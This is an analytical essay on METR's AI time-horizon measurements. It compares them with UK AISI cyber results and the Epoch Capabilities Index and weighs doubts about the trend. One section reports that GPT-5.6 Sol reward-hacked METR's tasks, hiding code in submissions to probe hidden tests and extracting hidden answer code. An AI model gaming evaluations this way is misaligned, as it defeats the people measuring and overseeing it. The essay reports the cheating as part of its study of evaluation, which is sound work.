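Although the confidence intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos overlap almost completely, the two estimates share much of their error. METR could therefore be fairly confident that Mythos was the stronger model, but not about how much stronger it was.

The Mythos result caused some alarm online. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at the 50% level, and that METR's tasks left plenty of room to measure models at an 80% success rate. He was right about the room, because an agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.5 would have an 80% time horizon of a little over two hours, and METR had many tasks around that length. METR could have kept tracking the 80% figure after the 50% figure became unreliable. But the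 choice of success rate does not affect whether a model has improved, and METR exists to measure the best models, so a gap in its ability to do so was a real problem.

METR's policy is to publish a value once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. By early September 2026, it had published no new values since the one for Mythos. The missing models included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last of which METR had tested before release.

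### Longer tasks in November 2026

The series resumed on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's evaluations of public models on the new task set, TH2. If a model had a time horizon of 12 hours in February, extending the earlier trends would put the frontier at about 33 hours by the date of the update with a doubling time of 196 days, about 55 hours with 131 days, and about 113 hours with 89 days. Even the lowest of these estimates is twice the length at which TH1.1 stopped being reliable, so the new set needed much longer tasks.

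Timing people on tasks that long takes a lot of skilled work. If three people each had to complete a 40-hour task, a single human baseline would take 120 hours, not counting time spent by anyone who gave up. Twenty such tasks would take 2,400 hours, almost as much as all the human attempts in the 2025 paper. METR had already estimated the lengths of most of the long tasks in TH1.1 instead of timing them, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates too. Any value in the range of days or weeks is therefore likely to depend more on someone's judgement of how long a person would need than on timed attempts.

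The main finding, according to Newsroom America's account of MIT Technology Review's reporting, is that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. These involve work that a program can check, such as coding, and models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. Progress evidently did not stall when the old tasks ran out, which makes it less likely that the rise to 16 hours only reflected models mastering one particular set of problems. The finding does not establish how fast the models are improving, since growth that doubles every three months and growth that doubles every seven are both exponential.

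Newsroom America also states that METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, but that plot, from March 2025, showed them doubling every seven months. Four months is close to the doubling time of 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026 from models released since 2023. The error makes a disputed change in the trend look as if it had been there from the start.

A model's time horizon on TH2 can't simply extend the TH1.1 trend line, because the difference would combine any progress in AI with the effect of the new tasks. Separating the two requires comparing models that METR has tested on both sets. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January, estimates for the same model changed by up to 57%, even though most of the TH1.1 tasks were old.

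### One steady exponential, a faster one, or a curve that keeps steepening?

The simplest account is that a single exponential has held since 2019 and that recent models are a little above it, as models sometimes are. METR defends the choice of an exponential by showing that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than two alternatives. These were a straight line, which would mean that time horizons grow by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbola, which gets steeper until it reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, on which growth would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

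This comparison is good evidence about the years it covers, but it ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before any of the disputed models. METR's intervals are more informative about those models. On TH1, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, so a steady 196 days was still possible. On TH1.1 it runs from 107 to 161 days, which rules out 196 days if we consider only random variation in the tasks and runs. Someone who believes in one unbroken seven-month trend now has to argue that either the TH1.1 tasks or the 2023 starting point is misleading.

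A more popular view is that growth switched to a faster rate in about 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about TH1.1, puts the recent rate at about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024. Ten times a year means doubling every 110 days, a more cautious estimate than METR's 89. The timing fits a change in training. From 2024, developers made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for most of METR's tasks.

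If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the speed-up may not last. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches half, it can at most double, and after that the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The forum post therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

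Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this explanation. It found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine-learning problems without outside tools, a kind of task that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. We would expect this contrast if the training method were responsible. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

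Others think that the doubling time is shrinking, which would make growth faster than exponential. Greenblatt's figures of 210, 185 and then 135 days look like this pattern, although he did not draw that conclusion. The TH1.1 values do not show it. The time horizon doubled every 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. These are rough figures from pairs of models, and the uncertainty about GPT-4o alone could account for the difference, but they give no reason to think that growth was still speeding up during 2025.

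The forecast that the curve would steepen also did badly that year. The superexponential line in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5's results came out, a commenter in tdo's thread compared them with that line and could not see how any model would reach four hours by then, since GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. In December, Opus 4.5 held the record for the 50% time horizon, and its 80% time horizon was 27 minutes.

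The case for continuing acceleration is stronger in 2026, but it comes mostly from measurements other than time horizons. METR, in an investigation inside Anthropic, used an index of many benchmarks and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a less dramatic reading, in which progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. He concedes that the public models alone allow that reading. If he is right, measurements limited to public models, like those of Kinniment and colleagues, will show the acceleration late.

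## Do other evaluators and other kinds of task show the same trend?

Other measurements mostly match METR's finding that AI has improved quickly, and two of them show the length of task AI can do recently doubling every four to five months. The measurements differ far more on the length itself, which varies more than a hundredfold between fields. Only one, from a British government institute, repeats METR's kind of measurement with its own tasks and test runs.

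### Nine other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR checked whether its trend held beyond its own tasks by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Two cover mathematics (MATH and Mock AIME), two cover programming (LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified), and one covers hard science questions (GPQA Diamond). The other four cover computer use (OSWorld), questions about videos (Video-MME), robotics (RLBench) and self-driving cars (Tesla FSD). *Jolting Hypothesis Confirmed* (Orban, 2025) reproduces METR's summary of the results.

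METR had not run these tests itself, so it lacked some of the data its usual method requires. It often had to estimate how long the tasks take humans, and sometimes other key numbers too. It had better data for GPQA Diamond, thanks to Epoch AI.

An evaluator can estimate a time horizon from a single overall score by knowing roughly how long the tasks take people and assuming a slope for the success curve. Suppose a third of a benchmark's tasks take one minute, a third take four minutes and a third take 16. With a slope of 0.6, a model that scores 50% has a time horizon of four minutes, and a model that scores 73% has a time horizon of 16 minutes. If the slope is really 0.4, the better model's time horizon is 26 minutes, and the improvement from 50% to 73% is 2.7 doublings instead of two. A wrong guess about the slope therefore distorts the doubling time as well as the time horizon.

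The median doubling time across the nine benchmarks was about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. METR's description of these rates as "generally similar" to its own is generous, because a time horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 17 months grows by about 60%. Five of the nine benchmarks test mathematics, science or programming, so the median would have come from that group even if the other four had been the slowest. A benchmark can't give a doubling time until some models succeed at it, so the study leaves out any field where AI has made no measurable progress. The study is good evidence that rapid growth isn't confined to METR's tasks, but weak evidence that different fields share one rate.

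Orban read the result as METR's doubling time falling from seven months to four. In fact, the four-month figure describes other benchmarks.

The levels differed much more than a reader might expect from METR's word "similar". Many of the reasoning and coding benchmarks gave time horizons of an hour or more, but agents that had to operate a computer managed only about two minutes, possibly because they had poor tools. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people scored about 73% on the simple computer tasks in OSWorld, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40%. The gap between two minutes and an hour is thirtyfold, or about five doublings, so if both time horizons doubled every four months, computer use would reach a given level about 20 months after coding did. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ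 by several orders of magnitude.

For some benchmarks, a time horizon makes little sense. Models did much worse on hard LiveCodeBench and AIME problems than on easy ones, as METR's method requires. But on Video-MME, they did only slightly worse on questions about long videos than on questions about short ones. When success hardly depends on length, the curve is nearly flat, so a tiny change in the score changes the time horizon enormously. With a slope of 0.05, a model that succeeds at 60% of ten-minute tasks would have a time horizon of 46 hours, and one that succeeds at 62% would have a time horizon of 148 hours.

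Long videos probably show this pattern because the answer to a question about one may depend on a single short moment. Similarly, AI systems can quickly find a few facts in texts that would take most people days to read, but METR doesn't count this as a long task because many people could divide the reading between them.

### Cyber tasks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closer to replicating METR's work. It is a government organisation, founded in 2023, that tests models for dangerous capabilities. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), it gets access to models before launch, so it doesn't depend on METR for access or data.

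AISI measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the 50% time horizon on these tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. Using METR's method and experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take people, AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months, which it described as an upper bound. METR's TH1.1 values for GPT-4 and o3, which cover about the same period, imply a doubling every five months.

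The same publication includes results from AISI's own software tasks. On tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. METR's values fit these results fairly well. With a slope of 0.6, they imply that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would succeed at about 5% of two-hour tasks and o3 at about 50%.

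By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to 4.7 months, measured at the 80% time horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The later start date probably explains part of the drop. The eight-month figure covers progress since early 2023, while the newer one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. As with METR's data, a later start gives a faster trend. The change in success rate doesn't explain the drop, because the earlier estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. By then AISI had also timed experts on more than a third of its tasks, though it still relied on estimates for the rest.

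The faster figure doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's 80% time horizons over about the same period and got 4.2 months. Two organisations using different tasks therefore found nearly the same recent rate, which is the best evidence that METR's choice of tasks did not create its trend.

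AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models are comparable. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate time horizons for them. AISI found that recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos succeeded every time at all six, and GPT-5.5 did so at five, and at the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not measure how far above the trends the two models were because, like METR, it had run out of long tasks. It also could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

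For harder tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, though the network had no human defenders. AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. The result supports the view that cyber capabilities sped up in 2026, but it doesn't provide a new time horizon, which would require knowing how long a human expert would need to complete the range. The reported times are the just over five hours GPT-6.2 Astra took to finish and the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the test.

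### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures progress without using how long tasks take humans. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on 41 benchmarks, which are listed in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index puts successive benchmarks on one scale by using the results of models tested on more than one of them.

Suppose several models score 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one. Their results show roughly how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then compare an early model that took only the old benchmark with a later model that took only the new one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

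expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but Epoch AI follows item response theory more closely and estimates C, D and α together from the scores.

The slope matters because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

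Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The scores of other models can change when Epoch AI adds new results, even if nobody has retested them.

Epoch AI can build the index largely from public results because it needs only a model's overall score on each benchmark. Developers publish many of these scores when they release a model, and other organisations keep leaderboards. Developers may publish only their best scores, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests, according to its *FAQ*. These tests don't help when a developer has trained a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI accepts that the index can overrate such models. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers helped write it. But the index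 is Epoch AI's product, and its code is public.

### When the index sped up

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI also found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024.

The April date fits badly with the usual explanation, the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, but the interval for the date ended in August. Epoch AI's method may explain the early date. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and such lines can fit a sudden jump in scores only if the slope changes before the jump.

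Epoch AI removed this restriction in a later analysis and found that separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted new scores best. The line for reasoning models had an immediate jump and was two to three times as steep as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it's unclear from the data exactly how the speed-up happened.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that ECI scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. A straight line still fitted the reasoning models, so the index shows one speed-up in 2024 and no clear second one in 2026. AISI found GPT-5.5 far above its cyber trend, but on the ECI the model scored 1.5 points below the trend for its release date, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above it. Cyber capabilities may have improved faster than general ones, or a broad index may partly hide a jump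 in one field. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos, so it is unknown whether that model would have departed from the ECI trend.

### Converting points into time horizons

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR's doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day figure is the better comparison because it covers a period closer to the one in which the index rose 14 points a year.

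The rule for converting index points into doublings of the time horizon also depends on which METR task set one uses. GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher on the index than the first GPT-4. Its time horizon was 4.7 doublings longer on TH1, or one doubling for every 5.1 points, and 5.9 doublings longer on TH1.1, or one for every 4 points. At 4 points per doubling, an index gain of 14 points a year would mean that the time horizon doubles every 104 days.

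The conversion is even rougher for individual models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost identical index scores, but Opus 4.5's TH1.1 time horizon is 50% longer. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting nevertheless used Anthropic's internal version of the index to predict time horizons for Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7. Such predictions can substitute for a missing METR measurement, but they can't confirm METR's trend, because they assume the past relationship between index scores and time horizons continues.

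The close relationship between the two measures is also limited evidence of a broader trend, because both rely heavily on work that a program can check. Training aimed at such work would raise both measures even if other abilities improved more slowly.

### Which sources are independent?

AISI provides the most independent check on METR's tasks and timings because it wrote its own tasks, obtained its own human times and ran the models itself. But it used METR's method, so any flaw in treating human time as a measure of difficulty would affect both. The ECI is a better test of that assumption because it uses no human times.

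METR's July 2025 study is only partly independent. Other people built the benchmarks and produced most of the scores, but METR chose which benchmarks to include and estimated many of the human times. Epoch AI's page of METR time horizons takes its values directly from METR, so it isn't an independent check.

These sources provide little information about work that is hard to score automatically. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but readers can't use them to tell which field is improving fastest. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method puts these indices on the same scale as the general index, which removes any difference in their overall rates of progress.

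## How reliable are the numbers?

METR's results could be wrong in three ways. The time horizon for a particular model may be too long or too short, the doubling time may be off, and human working time may be a poor scale for AI ability, however carefully METR measures it. These errors are partly independent, since a mistake that lengthens every time horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

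### The people METR timed

*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's January 2026 essay in the AI publication Transformer, makes the harshest criticism of the levels. He finds it hard to name anything of substance that we can learn from the chart. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, but considers the human times a worse problem because the whole vertical axis depends on them. METR recruited the people who did its HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional network. The 2025 paper had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task, and Witkin suspects that the hardest tasks had fewer. He argues that we can't generalise from three people in one social circle to software engineers as a whole.

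He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so slow workers earned more. The bonuses he describes partly offset this. Whoever finished a task fastest got a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. On a task that took two hours on average, someone on $100 an hour would gain $100 by taking an extra hour and $200 by finishing first. The bonus gave people good reason to hurry if they had a chance of winning, but little if they knew they were slow. It is hard to say whether the hourly pay or the bonus had the larger effect.

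The closest thing to a reply is the list of limitations that METR published on 22 January. Thomas Kwa, lead author of the 2025 paper, wrote it for critics in general and did not name Witkin. He conceded most of the facts, including that some tasks have only an estimated human time and the rest were timed only a few times. He said METR did the least work needed for a sufficiently robust result. He also agreed that the choice of people matters, since top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. But he argued that a few timings per task are enough for METR's purpose, because adding random errors to the human times barely changed the results. The tasks also differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

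Figures METR published in March 2026 support Witkin on the size of the sample. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length. With that much variation, the geometric mean of three independent attempts should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. Across 228 tasks, errors of that size mostly cancel out, except among the longest tasks. Witkin's point about the shared network is stronger, because a tendency that everyone shares doesn't cancel out. If METR's acquaintances work twice as fast as typical professionals, timing more of them wouldn't correct the error.

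In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much such errors could matter. ErnestScribbler published the code and disclosed that AI wrote nearly all of it. The reanalysis included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's intervals leave out, when calculating the time horizons and the doubling time. This widened the models' confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect, because if all the human times were off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A published value of five hours could then mean anything from about two hours to eleven and a half.

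Some corrections make AI look better. METR discards failed human attempts, but a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa had also said that doing so would increase the measured task lengths.

Witkin also worries about the levels because models may have memorised some of the answers. About 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, and he found that around a third of the task families he could identify in the 2025 set had them too. In its March post, METR tested this by recalculating the time horizons without the public tasks. Most changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

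Nearly all of that drop came from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts at each, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised information about RE-Bench. METR noted that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at making programs run faster or score higher, which these tasks require. That seems a reasonable explanation. However, METR counted only 18% of the HCAST tasks in TH1.1 as public, so its check may not have removed every task that worries Witkin.

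### At the edge of the task set

Four tasks could change the result so much because Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the model's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The official interval is even wider, from 5 to 66 hours.

Becker's figure of 14.5 hours is higher than the 12 hours now on METR's chart, probably because METR has since corrected a mistake. On 3 March 2026, it removed a penalty on steep slopes that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those for older models.

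An overly shallow curve makes a strong model's time horizon look too long, because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon and the data fix the curve at the short end. If an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, for example, its predicted success rate falls to 50% at 6.8 hours with a slope of 0.5, but at 8.5 hours with a slope of 0.45. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its time horizon, so a shallow curve makes the estimate too short. The mistake therefore made growth look slightly too fast. Even if the correction cut Opus 4.5's time horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4o's unchanged, the doubling time between the two models would rise only from 93 days to 98.

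Finding one mistake led METR to look for other choices that might affect its estimates. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell despite the better performance because the fitted curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for a few failures at easy tasks. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

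METR then tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. These curves lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% time horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the other families. The most accurate method gave every model the same slope. This casts doubt on conclusions that rely on differences in slope, such as the conclusion that the 80% time horizon barely changed during 2025.

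Errors in the human times also make long time horizons less reliable. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam are likely to include many who were lucky. To judge the effect, METR added further errors to the data, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to data with no errors. This reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

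Most of METR's alternatives lowered the values for recent models but kept them inside the published intervals. METR still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### When the model cheats

All these corrections depend on METR being able to tell whether an attempt succeeded. This became a problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating, or reward hacking, than it had seen from any public model tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

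METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for someone who needs the work done properly. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate it, because finding the answer then gets the same credit as a day of programming. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

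The results differ so much because METR has few tasks long enough to distinguish one long time horizon from another. With a slope of 0.5, an agent with a time horizon of 11.3 hours should succeed at 56% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a time horizon of 270 hours at 93%. If all 31 of METR's tasks of eight hours or more were exactly eight hours long, the second agent would complete about 11 more of them than the first. Cheating on a third of these tasks could therefore account for the whole difference between the results.

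The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the most generous rule gives it a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks.

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement may well be right, but it can't be used as evidence for the trend because it relies on it. METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two careful evaluators could get very different time horizons for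 the same model because they worded their instructions differently.

### Could the doubling time be wrong?

The doubling time has been much more stable than the individual time horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, including those that shifted the time horizons a lot. METR ran a similar check in its 2025 paper, leaving out the SWAA tasks that take people a few seconds. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 on the remaining tasks was within 11% of the rate from 2019 to 2025 on the full set.

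An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for short ones. AI would then have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data. On TH1.1, the rise from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 was six doublings. If the people who timed the long tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the short ones, the real rise would be seven doublings, and the doubling time would be 80 days instead of 93.

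The error could also go the other way. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR has only estimates of how long most of the longer tasks take humans, not measurements, so it may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. If those estimates are twice the true times, the same rise is only five doublings, with a doubling time of 112 days. Neither error is large enough to raise the doubling time from three months to seven.

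A different definition of the time horizon can change its growth rate far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human contractors. By that definition, the time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's definition over the same period.

Much of the difference may come from how the proposed measure is calculated. It marks the point where the success curves for humans and AI cross, and if the curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way. For example, with a slope of 0.5 for AI and 0.36 for humans, each doubling of the ordinary time horizon moves the crossing by 3.6 doublings. The measure also depends heavily on human failures, many of which had nothing to do with the difficulty of the task. It is therefore weak evidence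 that METR has missed a much faster trend.

Witkin rejects the argument that agreement with other benchmarks supports METR's growth rate. In a comment at Transformer, he wrote that those benchmarks often rely on guessed human times, have similarly unrealistic tasks, and are targets for which AI companies train aggressively, so they could all be wrong together. This is a fair objection to METR's own comparison of nine benchmarks, but a weaker one to the similar recent rate that the UK AI Security Institute found with its own cyber tasks.

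Even a reliable estimate of past growth leaves future growth uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to the TH1.1 data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates of past growth, but very different forecasts.

### Do equal steps on the chart mean equal progress?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in TH1.1. They estimated how hard each task was for AI, largely from which systems succeeded at it, and let the effect of a doubling vary with task length. Each doubling added about the same difficulty over most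 of the range, but very little between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three.

They checked this by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results on each group from the other four. Their versions predicted the results better than METR's type of formula on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from six systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those systems were outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same estimates.

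A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on the chart. The flat stretch also makes the fastest doubling time less reliable, because the trend line from 2024 starts with GPT-4o at five minutes, where a small change in performance can move the time horizon a lot. If GPT-4o's time horizon were 15 minutes, the doubling time between it and Opus 4.5 would be 126 days instead of 93.

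The longer trend holds up because it closely matches a measure of ability that isn't expressed in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian calculated this ability score for each system from its results across all the tasks. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's chart almost exactly, and more closely than the statisticians' own improved time horizons did. The chart therefore shows relative ability on METR's tasks well, even in the range where its minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in TH1.1. METR's newest task set, TH2, depends on such tasks.

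Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming, but each extra correct answer on a mathematics test is not the same amount of ability. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Lewis thinks that benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and time horizons can likewise show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

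He compares Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, the second model would have added 426 minutes' worth in about ten weeks, more than the whole previous history of computing had produced, and almost nobody would accept that. Treating each doubling as an equal step is more believable, but the data don't require that choice.

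Lewis also offers an explanation for the exponential growth in time horizons. The time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially with how hard they find it, and a less able person takes some multiple of the time a more able one needs. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to completing roughly another 6% of the set. The same results can therefore appear as exponential growth in time horizons or as steady growth in test scores. He thinks METR's steep curve and the ECI's much straighter line show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

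This is a good argument against saying that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as capable. It is a weaker objection to METR's original question, because an hour of human work is a unit of time, whatever it implies about intelligence, and predicting when AI will complete month-long software tasks doesn't require a capability scale with equal units.

Lewis's explanation of the 2024 speed-up casts more doubt on METR's results. METR combines the very short SWAA tasks with the longer HCAST tasks, and Lewis suspects that HCAST separates models more sharply. A long task is something like a chain of small steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 50 steps 61% of the time, but at 98% per step it will complete the chain only 36% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration once models had mastered SWAA and their measured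 progress depended on HCAST. The ECI may have a similar problem, because many new reasoning benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward. If so, the two measures would share a distortion, and their agreement would not be independent evidence of a speed-up.

Lewis calls his evidence about the ECI far from conclusive. For METR, he cites an experiment in which counting Opus 4.6's failures at short tasks as successes lowered its time horizon. But METR also found that dropping the SWAA tasks changes time horizons by less than 10%, which suggests that failures at short HCAST tasks contributed more to the drop than failures at SWAA tasks did. Even if Lewis is right, the error would mostly be in the comparison with earlier years. METR measured the growth since 2024 mainly on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so the recent rate would still describe progress on those tasks.

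### Which conclusions survive

Growth is still rapid after allowing for all of these objections. Removing the public tasks and correcting for errors in the human times would together reduce METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. That is about 90 times the estimate of three and a half minutes for the first GPT-4, released less than three years earlier. The doubling time between the two models would rise from 138 days to 163, which is shorter than the 196 days of the trend since 2019. Kwa accepts many of the criticisms but stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months.

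The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is weaker because it depends on the values for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which fall in the range where the time a task takes humans is least informative about its difficulty. A doubling time of three to five months since 2024 is plausible for software tasks that a program can check, but 89 days is too precise.

Individual time horizons are the least reliable numbers. For most models, the true value could easily be half or twice the published one, and Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. The values for Opus 4.6 and Mythos show that these models can do many tasks that take people several hours, but not whether the limit is nearer to one working day or one working week. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even whether it can do many tasks of several hours depends on how METR scores the cheating.

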